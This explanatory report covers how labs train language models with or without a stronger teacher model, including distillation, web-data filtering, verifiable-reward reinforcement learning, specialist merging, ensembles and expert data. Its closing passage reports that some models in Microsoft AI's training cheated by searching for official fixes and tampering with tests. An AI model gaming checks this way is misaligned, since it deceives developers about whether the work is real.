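*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini et al., 2024) compared training data from two Gemma 2 models, using equal compute to sample from each. For each problem in the MATH dataset, the researchers sampled 10 solutions from the 27-billion-parameter model or 30 from the 9-billion one, then discarded those with wrong final answers. The smaller model solved more of the problems at least once and found more distinct solutions. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 5.8% higher, in relative terms, when trained on the smaller model's solutions than on the larger model's. Even the 27-billion-parameter model improved more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own.

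The smaller model's advantage came from making more attempts. When each model wrote one solution per problem, the larger model's solutions were better for training. The smaller model also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning more often. When Bansal and colleagues didn't use the known answers to discard wrong solutions, the larger Gemma model's data was slightly better, so the answer key, which came from neither model, apparently made up for some of the smaller model's weakness. In the same experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 models, the cheaper model's data was better with or without the answer key, but Bansal and colleagues matched those models by price, which may not reflect compute.

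The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, even when each teacher writes the same number of answers. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained students of 7 billion parameters on 31,600 examples from each teacher. After training on mathematics questions, students of QwQ-32B averaged 44.2, against 41.6 for students of DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B is much smaller than R1 and scores 23 points lower on JEEBench, a set of difficult engineering entrance questions. R1's students were still better at programming, by 14.9 to 10.9. In the project's later paper, *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied models that carry out tasks on a computer and again found that the best-performing model isn't necessarily the best teacher.

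Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, paired 11 teachers with five students. Here are three of the teachers, with average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Llama 3.1 8B student | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
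| GPT-OSS-120B, 120 billion | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 4 billion | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 |

The 4-billion-parameter teacher roughly matched or beat R1 with all five students. However, its own score is nearly as high as R1's, and Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models by distilling much larger ones. The result is therefore good evidence that a teacher can need little compute to run, but weaker evidence that no large model was needed.

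Yang and colleagues think the best solutions are somewhat unfamiliar to the student, but not too unfamiliar to learn from. For each solution, they add up the ranks of its tokens in the student's predictions and divide by the sum of the tokens' surprisals, −log p. Lower ratios are better. For example, a token with a probability of 0.05 that is the student's third choice gives 3 / 3.0 = 1. A token with a probability of 0.0005 that ranks 200th gives 200 / 7.6, or about 26, and is probably too unfamiliar to learn from. Across the teachers, this ratio predicted the students' results well, with an average rank correlation of 0.86.

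*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports contrary evidence from a test that used OpenThoughts questions with QwQ-32B and two versions of R1 as teachers. The newer, stronger version of R1 was the best teacher and QwQ-32B the worst, whereas Guha and colleagues had found QwQ-32B to be a better teacher than R1. Mistral's results with its Ministral models differed by training stage. According to *Ministral 3*, a smaller teacher worked better than a much stronger one in pre-training, but the students benefited from a more capable teacher in post-training. A developer therefore can't safely choose a teacher, stronger or weaker, by benchmark scores alone.

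### What comes from the writer and what from the source?

Rewritten web text seems to get most of its value from the source page and the new format, since a 70-billion-parameter writer did no better than one with 8 billion. Some of the writer's knowledge probably still reaches the student. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, students trained on rewritten text alone scored 44.0, against 34.1 for students trained on the original pages. Maini and colleagues suggest that the writer corrected errors while rewriting. They also checked that rewritten passages were close in meaning to the originals, but a passage with one corrected error would easily pass that check.

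A stronger model should help most when it writes from only a topic or keyword, but the rephrasing studies above varied the writer's size only for rewritten text. Some indirect evidence suggests the advantage may be modest. DatologyAI compared plain summaries of web pages by an 8-billion-parameter model with Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories by the much larger Mixtral 8x7B. Models trained on the summaries averaged 46.7%, and those trained on Cosmopedia averaged 47.1%. But the benchmarks mostly test basic knowledge and common sense, so they wouldn't show whether a stronger model writes better training data for a subject like graduate physics.

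Worked solutions transfer the most from the teacher, because they record a search that the student hasn't done. A small teacher can be good enough if it sometimes solves the problems and there is an answer key to check its solutions against. If it never solves a problem, more attempts produce no correct solutions to train on, and the developer needs a stronger model or a person who can solve it.

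## Is selecting better data a gain that needs no teacher?

Data curation can also depend on other models. The makers of the best-known open datasets of 2024 used large language models to help decide which text was good. Curation still seems to depend on other models less than distillation or synthetic data does, because the student trains only on text that already existed.

Simple rules can provide some of the gain without a teacher. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo et al., 2024) describes how Hugging Face reduced 96 snapshots of the public web to 15 trillion tokens. One rule drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Together with two similar rules, it removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. But simple curation can also make the data worse. When the team removed every page that also appeared in a later snapshot, only a tenth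 of a 2013 snapshot survived, and that tenth was worse training data than the pages removed. It had more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online for years and reappear in later snapshots.

### How a large model's judgement gets into a filter

Hugging Face then made a stricter selection called FineWeb-Edu. It had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a prompt that focused on school-level knowledge so that the model wouldn't favour technical papers. Grading all 15 trillion tokens this way would have taken about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the team trained a small classifier on the 460,000 graded pages and used it to predict grades for the rest. They kept pages with a predicted grade of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

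A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. With ordinary FineWeb, the scores were 33% and 46%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. It took about eight times as many tokens, 300 billion, to reach a similar score with Matrix, the next best open dataset on that test.

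Grading the sample took little compute. At about 1,200 tokens a page, it used around 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 2% of the compute for the 350-billion-token run. Running the classifier over the whole collection took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, about 1.7 times as long as the 350-billion-token run would need at the training speed that *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives for a model of similar size. The filter would therefore not be worth running for one small model, but Hugging Face published the selected text, so later users don't have to repeat the work. These figures exclude the training of Llama 3 70B, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Attributing a thousandth of that to FineWeb-Edu would add 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than the 350-billion-token run used.

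DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a public contest in which entrants filter the same raw web text and train a model on the result with a fixed recipe. The organizers' own filter is a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of words on a page, so it takes very little compute to run. They trained it to distinguish about 200,000 good examples from 200,000 ordinary web pages. The good examples were popular answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and entries from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of questions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The organizers then kept the top-scoring tenth of the pages that had passed simpler filters.

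A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this selection, scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute, but the two models differ in more than their data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) gives a cleaner estimate, based on scaling laws fitted to over 500 models trained for the study. Its results imply that DCLM's classifier reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 2.2, compared with training on the lightly cleaned text it selects from.

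### How much of the gain depends on the large model?

Li and colleagues compared several filters by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on the text each filter selected. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, where 0 matches guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Filter | What judges the pages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | No model | 27.5 |
| AskLLM | A language model, asked whether each page is useful | 28.6 |
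| Perplexity | A 154-million-parameter model | 29.0 |
| Average of top logits | The same 154-million-parameter model | 29.2 |
| DCLM's classifier | Word patterns learned from Reddit and GPT-4 answers | 30.2 |

The 154-million-parameter model was trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers. Filtering with it gave more than half the benefit of the best filter and worked better than asking a language model directly.

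At 7 billion parameters, the score depended heavily on which texts the classifier was given as good examples. Using Reddit and GPT-4 answers led to a score of 41.0. Using a mixture of Wikipedia, books and linked web pages, similar to the one OpenAI used to filter GPT-3's data, led to 37.5. RefinedWeb, a dataset made without any such classifier, scored 36.9. Nearly all the gain over RefinedWeb at this size therefore came from using explanatory answers as the examples. GPT-4's writing may have been the reason, or explanations of any kind may be a better guide to useful text than encyclopedia entries. We can't tell which from this comparison, because it added the Reddit and GPT-4 answers together.

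Either way, little of GPT-4's knowledge can reach the student. Its answers don't go into the selected text, and a decision to keep or drop a page carries at most one bit of information. The filter takes from GPT-4 a choice of what matters, which a person could also make in principle, but Li and colleagues found that human judgements of page quality had limited value for choosing training text. They ran 416 baseline experiments and used benchmark scores to decide what worked, so the filter took a lot of experiment compute as well as GPT-4's examples.

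Mizrahi and colleagues selected data explicitly by its similarity to benchmarks. They took more than 14,000 practice questions from standard tests and found the most similar web pages with a small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that can be compared. They then used a classifier that needs little compute to extend the ranking to the whole collection. Models trained on their selection needed 2.1 times less compute to reach the same scores as models trained on DCLM's. When they chose pages using 39 other benchmarks instead, results on the original tests still matched or beat those from the existing datasets. The method doesn't use a large model for grading, but it relies on somebody having written good test questions.

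Other recent datasets vary in how much they rely on models. *FineWeb2* (2025) uses statistics to adapt FineWeb's rules to other languages. One option is to set each threshold to remove the same share of text as in English. Microsoft AI kept synthetic text out of MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training, but it used a language model to judge the quality of some web pages and a small Qwen3 model to find documents with nearly the same meaning. A developer without access to these models would have had to find substitutes.

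### Selection by smaller models

If selection mainly passes on a teacher's abilities, small models should be bad at it. Perplexity filtering can test this directly. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss, so it is high for text the model predicts badly. A developer uses a reference model to compute the perplexity of every page, then keeps the pages that fall within a chosen range.

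*When Less is More* (Marion et al., 2023) tested reference models from 124 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger ones selected better text, but the difference was modest. A student trained on text selected by the largest model had a perplexity 2.2% better than the best result with the smallest, which had about 1/400 as many parameters.

A reference model the same size as the student can also help. In *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024), a 125-million-parameter model scored the training text for another model of the same size. Dropping 40% of the text by perplexity lowered the new model's perplexity on a separate news collection from 90 to 84, while dropping 40% at random raised it to 94. Both models are tiny by current standards, but the gain can't have come from a larger one.

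Google DeepMind has gone further with image models. Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023), in *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, score each training example by its "learnability":

learnability = loss of the current model − loss of a trained reference model

If the current model has a loss of 4 on a photograph of an unusual bird and the reference model has a loss of 1, the score is the difference, 3, so the photograph is worth training on. An easy photograph might give both models a loss of 0.1, and one with the wrong label might give both a loss of 6. Both photographs would score zero, because the current model has already learned the easy one and would learn nothing useful from the mislabeled one.

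Scoring takes compute too, so selection saves compute only if

(3 × F_L + ρ × F_S) × β + 3 × F_R < 3 × F_L

F_L is the compute for one forward pass of the model in training, F_R is the same for the reference model, and F_S is the compute to score one candidate. The method scores ρ candidates for each one it uses, and β is the share of the usual training steps that it still needs. In one experiment, each scoring model took 1/47 as much compute to run as the model in training. The method scored two candidates for every one it kept and needed 26% fewer steps. Setting F_L to 1 gives (3 + 2 × 2/47) × 0.74 + 3/47 = 2.35, against 3 for ordinary training. This is a saving of about 22%, after counting the compute for scoring and for the reference model.

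The saving disappears if the full-sized model has to score the candidates. An earlier method called RHO works that way, and in the same study it used 79% more compute than ordinary training without learning any faster. The reference model doesn't have to be trained beforehand, though. When the researchers trained a small one alongside the main model, selection worked almost as well as with a pre-trained one. This is clearly selection without a stronger model, but the total saving in that smaller experiment was only 2%.

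Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) report a much larger gain from the group's later method, JEST, in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*. They train models to match images with captions. How much a model learns from one pair depends on the other pairs in the batch, because it must tell them apart, so JEST chooses whole batches. The version that used the least compute matched a model trained on 40 billion examples after 4 billion, with about a tenth of the compute. Scoring images at low resolution kept the extra compute to 10% per step.

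That tenth includes the compute for scoring examples but not for training the reference model (4 billion × 1.1 / 40 billion = 11%). If the reference model had trained on 2 billion examples with the usual compute per example, the total would be 16%. The reference model learned from about 600 million strictly filtered image-caption pairs, many with new captions written by other Google models. It was weaker than an ordinarily trained model on six of eight tests, so JEST didn't need a stronger model as its guide, but it did need that carefully chosen data. An earlier version of the method improved results by only 0.3% with a loosely filtered reference set, compared with 2.7% with a strictly filtered one.

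### When selection costs more than it saves

A developer who wants the best 10% of a collection has to score all of it. If the scoring model has n parameters, the student has N, and the developer keeps a fraction k of P tokens, then

scoring compute / training compute = (2 × n × P) / (6 × N × k × P) = n / (3 × k × N)

With k = 0.1 and a scoring model as large as the student, scoring takes 3.3 times as much compute as one pass of training on the selected text. With a scoring model 50 times smaller, scoring adds only 7% to the training compute. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) gives similar formulas for fine-tuning. In that setting, the developer may want only a small part of a very large collection, so scoring can easily take most of the total compute.

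Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested how much this matters by fine-tuning more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared four ways to choose examples for a particular task:

| Method | What it measures | Compute per example |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words shared with examples of the task | Almost none |
| Embedding | Similarity in meaning, using a small model | Very little |
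| Perplexity | Loss under a model tuned to the task | One forward pass |
| LESS | Whether training on the example would change the model in the direction the task needs | About three forward passes |

LESS was consistently the best method when only training compute was counted. But scoring an example with LESS takes as much compute as three forward passes, the same as a training step. If the scoring model is as large as the student, a developer could therefore have trained the student on the whole collection with the compute used for scoring.

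When the compute used for selection is counted, the two lower-compute methods did best for students of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS did better only for a 70-billion-parameter student, with a 7-billion-parameter model doing the scoring. Yin and Rush estimate that the student has to be about 5 times as large as the scoring model for perplexity to be worth its compute, and 10 times as large for LESS. Reusing the LESS calculations for several tasks also helps, but with a 7-billion-parameter model it took 20 tasks to beat the lower-compute methods.

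Compute-intensive data selection is therefore worthwhile mainly when the scoring model is much smaller than the student. This suits a frontier developer, which has many smaller models but no larger one.

### Why a filter that wins in small runs can lose in large ones

Strict filters leave less data, so a large training run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed the effect of this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using image-caption models and a collection of 128 million pairs. A popular filter that kept the best 10% raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the model trained on 128 million examples in total, including repeats. Beyond about 450 million, when the model had seen each filtered example about 35 times, training on the unfiltered collection worked better.

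They describe the decline with a half-life. If b measures how quickly new examples reduce the error, its value after k repeats is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. Good examples start with a better b, but a mediocre example the model has never seen can eventually be worth more than an excellent one it has seen thirty times.

Text has the same problem. DCLM's selection from its full collection contains 3.8 trillion tokens, so a 30-trillion-token training run, as long as MAI-Thinking-1's, would go through it about eight times. A looser filter reduces the repetition. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), lowering FineWeb-Edu's threshold from 3 to 2 expands the dataset from 1.3 to 5.4 trillion tokens.

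Repetition may not be the only reason to loosen filters as compute grows. Mizrahi and colleagues found that, even without repeated text, the best filter for their method kept the top 3% of text at 10²⁰ FLOP. Extrapolating from scaling runs that stopped at 10²², they predicted that the best filter would keep the top 30% at 10²³. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in a similar test with quality classifiers and suggests that the extrapolation may explain the difference. The case for looser filters is therefore stronger when good text is scarce.

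In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested filtering with very little data. They started with only 670 million tokens of raw web text and trained models of various sizes on it for as long as it helped. All five filters beat the raw text at low compute. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text beat every filter with enough compute, including DCLM's, which kept 2.1% of the text. The tests measured how well models predicted cleaner text, so the raw data had no obvious advantage.

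Large models also trained well on data that included nonsense text. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to the training data. This hurt a 15-million-parameter model, but most of the mixtures eventually improved a 330-million-parameter one. The shuffled pages still showed which words occur together, and the larger model could apparently learn this without getting worse at ordinary sentences.

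Raw text is unlikely to replace filtered text soon. The researchers forecast that the full 240-trillion-token collection would begin to beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 Pro, one of its largest 2026 models. Filters should therefore still save compute in today's largest runs, but probably less than small experiments suggest.

DCLM seems to offer evidence against this. Ten datasets' scores in its 412-million-parameter runs had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores in its 7-billion-parameter runs, and scores in the 2.8-billion-parameter runs had a correlation of 0.98 with them. But the contest gives larger models proportionally more text to filter. DCLM's filter keeps 1.6% of it, which leaves about 7 billion of the 8 billion tokens the smallest run needs, and about 124 billion of the 138 billion the 7-billion-parameter run needs.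 Each model trains on the selected text about once, so the contest can't show what happens when good text runs out.

While developing an earlier model, Microsoft AI saw the ranking of two data mixtures reverse at larger scale. One mixture was rich in science and mathematics, and the other was about half code. Models with 5 billion active parameters predicted held-out science text better when trained on the science mixture. With 23 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the science mixture led early on, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through training. Microsoft AI traced this to two science sources with good but repetitive content, which made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture. It thinks these sources helped the smaller model but were not varied enough for the larger one. In small runs, it now reduces the amount of each source so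 that the model repeats the text as often as it would in the full run.

### Better for what?

A filter also affects which subjects a model learns well. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code than models trained on ordinary FineWeb, but worse at predicting Reddit, Twitter and general web pages. The filter favoured education and history over business, law, entertainment and travel. Mizrahi and colleagues likewise found that choosing pages to match a set of benchmarks raised scores on those benchmarks but somewhat weakened broader abilities.

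Some developers make these choices with explicit weights. When Microsoft AI compared data mixtures, coding counted for half the score, science and mathematics for 17.5% each, general knowledge for 10% and languages other than English for 5%. The final mixture was 55% code.

The AI company Magic has published figures that show how uneven the results can be. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much more compute other developers' models used than its own recipe would need to predict the same text equally well. These are the company's own measurements:

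| Test material | Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Compared with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 120× | 69× |
| Engineering papers | 48× | 38× |
| Physics papers | 29× | 24× |
| Mathematics papers | 21× | 22× |
| Private code | 48× | 47× |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127× | 15× |

The gains come from dozens of changes to the architecture, optimizer and training objective as well as the data, so the table doesn't measure curation alone. But each column compares the same two recipes throughout, and a better optimizer can't easily explain why the factor in one column is 120 for computer science papers and 21 for mathematics papers. Differences in the training text probably explain much of that gap. Small differences in loss also produce large factors, because ten times as much compute lowered the loss of Magic's own model on computer science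 papers only from 0.425 to 0.400 bits per byte.

Magic made the same calculation for 167 narrower subjects, each time against the best open model. Its chart runs from 0.01× to 100×, where a value below 1 means Magic's recipe needs more compute than the open model. The company wants a model for programming and AI research, and says it gives low priority to local news, sports and facts about notable people. An average over all 167 subjects would therefore depend heavily on how many were about software and how many about news.

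## What replaces the teacher when no stronger model exists?

Even the best filter can only choose among existing texts. To improve its model further, the lab with the world's strongest model needs examples or judgements better than that model's ordinary output. Without a stronger teacher, it can produce these with its own compute in several ways, or it can pay people who know more than the model does.

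### Attempts that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, the main method behind DeepSeek-R1, is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs no teacher, because a known answer or a suite of software tests marks the model's attempts. In GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, attempt i gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

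Here r_i is the attempt's reward, for example 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores +3.87, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem.

R1-Zero was an early public test of this method without example solutions. Guo and colleagues report that its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. During training, the model's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its reasoning also mixed English and Chinese, which made it hard to read.

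MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, is a fuller test because Microsoft AI also tried to keep model-written text out of pre-training. The model has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI pre-trained and mid-trained it on a total of 33.55 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning then started from a model that, as far as the company could ensure, had never been trained on another model's reasoning.

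The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 94.5% on AIME 2026. Microsoft AI had stopped collecting web pages for pre-training before the 2026 contest took place, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain that score. The model also scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software tasks. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) describes the SWE-Bench Pro result as level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, raters from the data company Surge preferred the MAI model to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft AI places it among the strongest models of its size. It didn't advance the frontier, but it is good evidence that a lab can get close to the frontier this way.

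Stronger models may still have influenced MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI collected web pages until September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1, and some reasoning text from R1 or similar models may have got past its filters. Language models also helped to prepare the exercises. The lab ran models of four strengths on each science and mathematics problem to rate its difficulty and remove faulty answer keys, and software agents built the programming environments. If any of these models or agents were stronger than MAI-Thinking-1, they influenced what it trained on, even though it didn't copy their solutions.

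### The cost of searching

RLVR uses a lot of compute because the model has to find the solutions itself. Microsoft AI sampled up to 128 attempts at each problem. Generating 128 attempts and training on them takes about 170 times as much compute as training on one ready-made solution of the same length.

To limit the waste, the lab first had the model attempt each problem 16 times and dropped the problem if almost none or almost all of the attempts succeeded. After the full 128 attempts, it kept only problems that the model had solved between 13 and 102 times. The model therefore learned mostly from problems it could already solve some of the time. The lab also limited answers to 8,000 tokens at first and raised the limit in stages to 128,000.

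Once a model has found the solutions, training another model on them takes little compute. Microsoft AI often took successful attempts from a reinforcement learning run and fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint, or a newly pre-trained model, on them. About a million attempts were enough for the fine-tuned model to match the one that produced them. If each attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, this training would take 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.03% of the compute for pre-training and mid-training.

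Microsoft AI used self-distillation to recover from crashed runs and to transfer its progress to better base models. The last run would look remarkably efficient if counted alone, but only because the same lab had already spent compute on the search in earlier runs.

### Specialists of equal size

Reinforcement learning in one subject can make a model worse at another, so many labs train separate specialists from one model and then distil them into a single student. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the specialist in the relevant subject scores each answer the student generates.

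Xiaomi introduced the name in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the other models that use the method.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared it with other ways of combining skills. They started from one fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model and trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each combined model achieved, averaged over the three subjects:

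| Method | Share of the specialists' improvement |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 94% |
| One reinforcement learning run on all subjects mixed together | 88% |
| Adding the specialists' changes in weights together | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

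Ma and colleagues call distillation more sample-efficient because it reached the specialists' level in two of the subjects after about 25,000 to 30,000 attempts in each, while the mixed run needed 150,000 to 180,000. But training the specialists had already taken 150,000 to 175,000 attempts each. Counting those, distillation used more attempts than the mixed run and produced a somewhat better model. It also let separate teams work in parallel, and a failed run in one subject didn't force the others to restart.

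The final distillation uses a small part of the total compute. Scoring by a specialist of the same size adds about a quarter to the compute the student needs to write an answer and train on it. Using more specialists doesn't increase this amount, because each answer goes to only one of them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about a model that learned from twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. Ma and colleagues found that scoring added almost no time to training, but that was because other machines, which also used compute, did it while the student was writing.

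The method's details also matter less than its name suggests. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models for MAI-Thinking-1 and combined them by ordinary fine-tuning on their answers, followed by a little more reinforcement learning. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed text matched on-policy distillation, and merging weights achieved most of the gain.

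### What merging can and can't pass on

Results from two large models show where the method works:

| Model and test | Before merging | Best teacher | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash, AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
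| Nemotron 3 Ultra, command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, very hard academic questions (HLE) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

The student usually comes close to its specialist teachers and sometimes passes them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) suggests that a specialist in office work may have helped the student with the data science tasks in Terminal-Bench. But on the hardest academic questions, the student closed only 17% of the gap to its teacher.

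NVIDIA's explanation is that the teacher can only score what the student writes, so training can reinforce the right approach only if the student already produces it sometimes. The reasoning specialist had learned its extra skill from 40 billion tokens of generated text, mostly from DeepSeek's models, that the student was never trained on. NVIDIA also used other companies' models for much of its fine-tuning data, so Nemotron 3 Ultra isn't a test of training without outside teachers.

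A stronger teacher can make this kind of training worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a 235-billion-parameter model that was better at mathematics but had a different training history. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 65.3 to 51.6, and to 0.4 in a version that matched the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position. From the start, the new teacher's predictions on the student's text had differed from the student's own about five times as much as the specialist's had.

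Brief fine-tuning on the teacher's kind of data can reduce this kind of mismatch. On GDPval, a test of professional office work, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 46.7 with this fine-tuning and 35.3 without it. A frontier lab may therefore lose little by having no larger model for the final step of combining skills, since its own specialists are already well matched to the student.

The specialists still have to learn their skills, in most cases through RLVR. A lab can repeat the cycle by making new specialists from the merged student. When Ma and colleagues did this for mathematics and instruction following, the combined model's share of the original specialists' improvement rose from 94% to 99%, and the new specialists reached 103%. These are real gains without an outside teacher, but we can't tell from one extra round how long such gains would continue.

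### The same model with more help

A model can also teach itself if the teacher copy works under better conditions than the student copy. Suppose a coding model often finishes a task without running the tests. At the point where the student should run them, it gives that action a probability of 0.1. The teacher, with the hint "run the tests before you finish" in its prompt, gives it 0.8. When the student does run the tests, the teacher's score for that action is log(0.8 / 0.1), or about +2.1, so training makes the action more likely. Eventually, the model should run the tests without the hint.

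Hugging Face reports that the software company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model in this way. The extra compute is small, about one forward pass over each answer. However, the hint must contain useful information, which may come from a person, an error message or a known solution. The model must also already be able to act on it. A hint such as "use a cleverer proof" won't help a model that can't find one.

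A teacher copy can also have the advantage of extra thinking time. When R1-Zero answered each AIME question 16 times and gave its most common answer, its score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. A lab could train the model on those majority answers so that it gets more of them right at the first attempt. Microsoft used a similar vote to produce some training answers for phi-4. Sampling 16 answers per question takes 16 times as much compute, and when the most common answer is wrong, no outside check corrects it, so training on it would make the mistake more frequent.

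Sometimes a model serves as its own teacher only to preserve what it already knows. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes NVIDIA's recipe for a later model, in which a copy of the student is the teacher for 10% of the distillation. Training on those prompts helps keep the student close to its earlier behaviour while it learns from the specialists.

### Several models distilled into one

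An ensemble provides a better teacher without new text or checks. Models that start from different random weights, or see the data in a different order, make partly different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancels out some of them. One explanation is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the data, so together they cover more.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* tested this with only 200 million tokens of web text. The researchers first improved ordinary training by penalizing large weights up to 30 times as strongly as usual, which stopped big models from memorizing the text. They extrapolated that even an infinitely large single model trained this way would reach a loss of 3.43, while a large enough ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would reach 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for ensembles.

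They then distilled eight models into one student with 300 million parameters. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size. Its loss was below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained in the ordinary way on the same text.

This method saves data but uses a great deal of compute. The best single model of that size trained on the text 16 times, so training eight of them takes 128 times as much compute as training one model on the text once, even before distillation. Ensembles of larger models performed as well as the usual recipe would with about five times as much text, again by extrapolation. This tradeoff could suit a lab that is running out of text. The study cites estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%. But while fresh text lasts, a frontier lab would probably gain more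 by using the compute for eight runs on one larger run.

### Paying experts

Human experts can supply facts and methods that no amount of compute would extract from a model's existing data. In a sense, a lab that trains on their written reasoning is distilling people. This is expensive, since a million solutions would cost $200 million if experts earn $100 an hour and take two hours to solve each problem and write out the reasoning.

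A model of MAI-Thinking-1's size would need about 9 × 10²² FLOP to make 128 attempts of 10,000 tokens each at every one of those million problems. On H100 chips running at a tenth of their peak speed, that is about 250,000 chip-hours, or roughly $500,000 at $2 an hour. So paying people to write solutions in bulk makes little sense where a program can check the answers.

Labs pay people to write problems, set standards and compare answers. Microsoft AI bought problems from outside companies and commissioned prompts with complicated instructions. It trained its reward model, which scores the quality of answers, only on human preferences. NVIDIA worked with data companies on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, then used two Chinese models, MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1, to produce the solutions.

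Guo and colleagues suggest that human reasoning may also hold a model back by steering it away from better methods that people don't use. Their results give this little support, since R1, which started from a few thousand edited examples, scored slightly higher on AIME than R1-Zero.

| Substitute | Main cost to the lab | What comes from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Checked attempts | Many attempts at each problem | Problems and checks |
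| Merged specialists | A reinforcement learning run for each specialist | Problems and checks |
| Hints | An extra forward pass over each answer | The hint |
| More thinking time | Several attempts for each training answer | Nothing |
| Ensembles | Several complete training runs | Nothing |
| Human experts | Wages | Knowledge and judgement |

In every row except the last, the lab produces the teaching signal mainly with its own compute. A full count of the compute these methods use would therefore include every attempt, specialist and ensemble member, as well as the final student's training.

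### When no program can check the answer

Even in programming, reliable checks are scarce. Microsoft AI started with 102 million proposed code changes from GitHub and narrowed them to 4.87 million candidates. Only 265,617 of those became practice environments that passed the lab's tests. Models also learn to cheat. During training, some searched the web or the project's history for the official fix, and others tampered with the tests, so the lab had to block each method.

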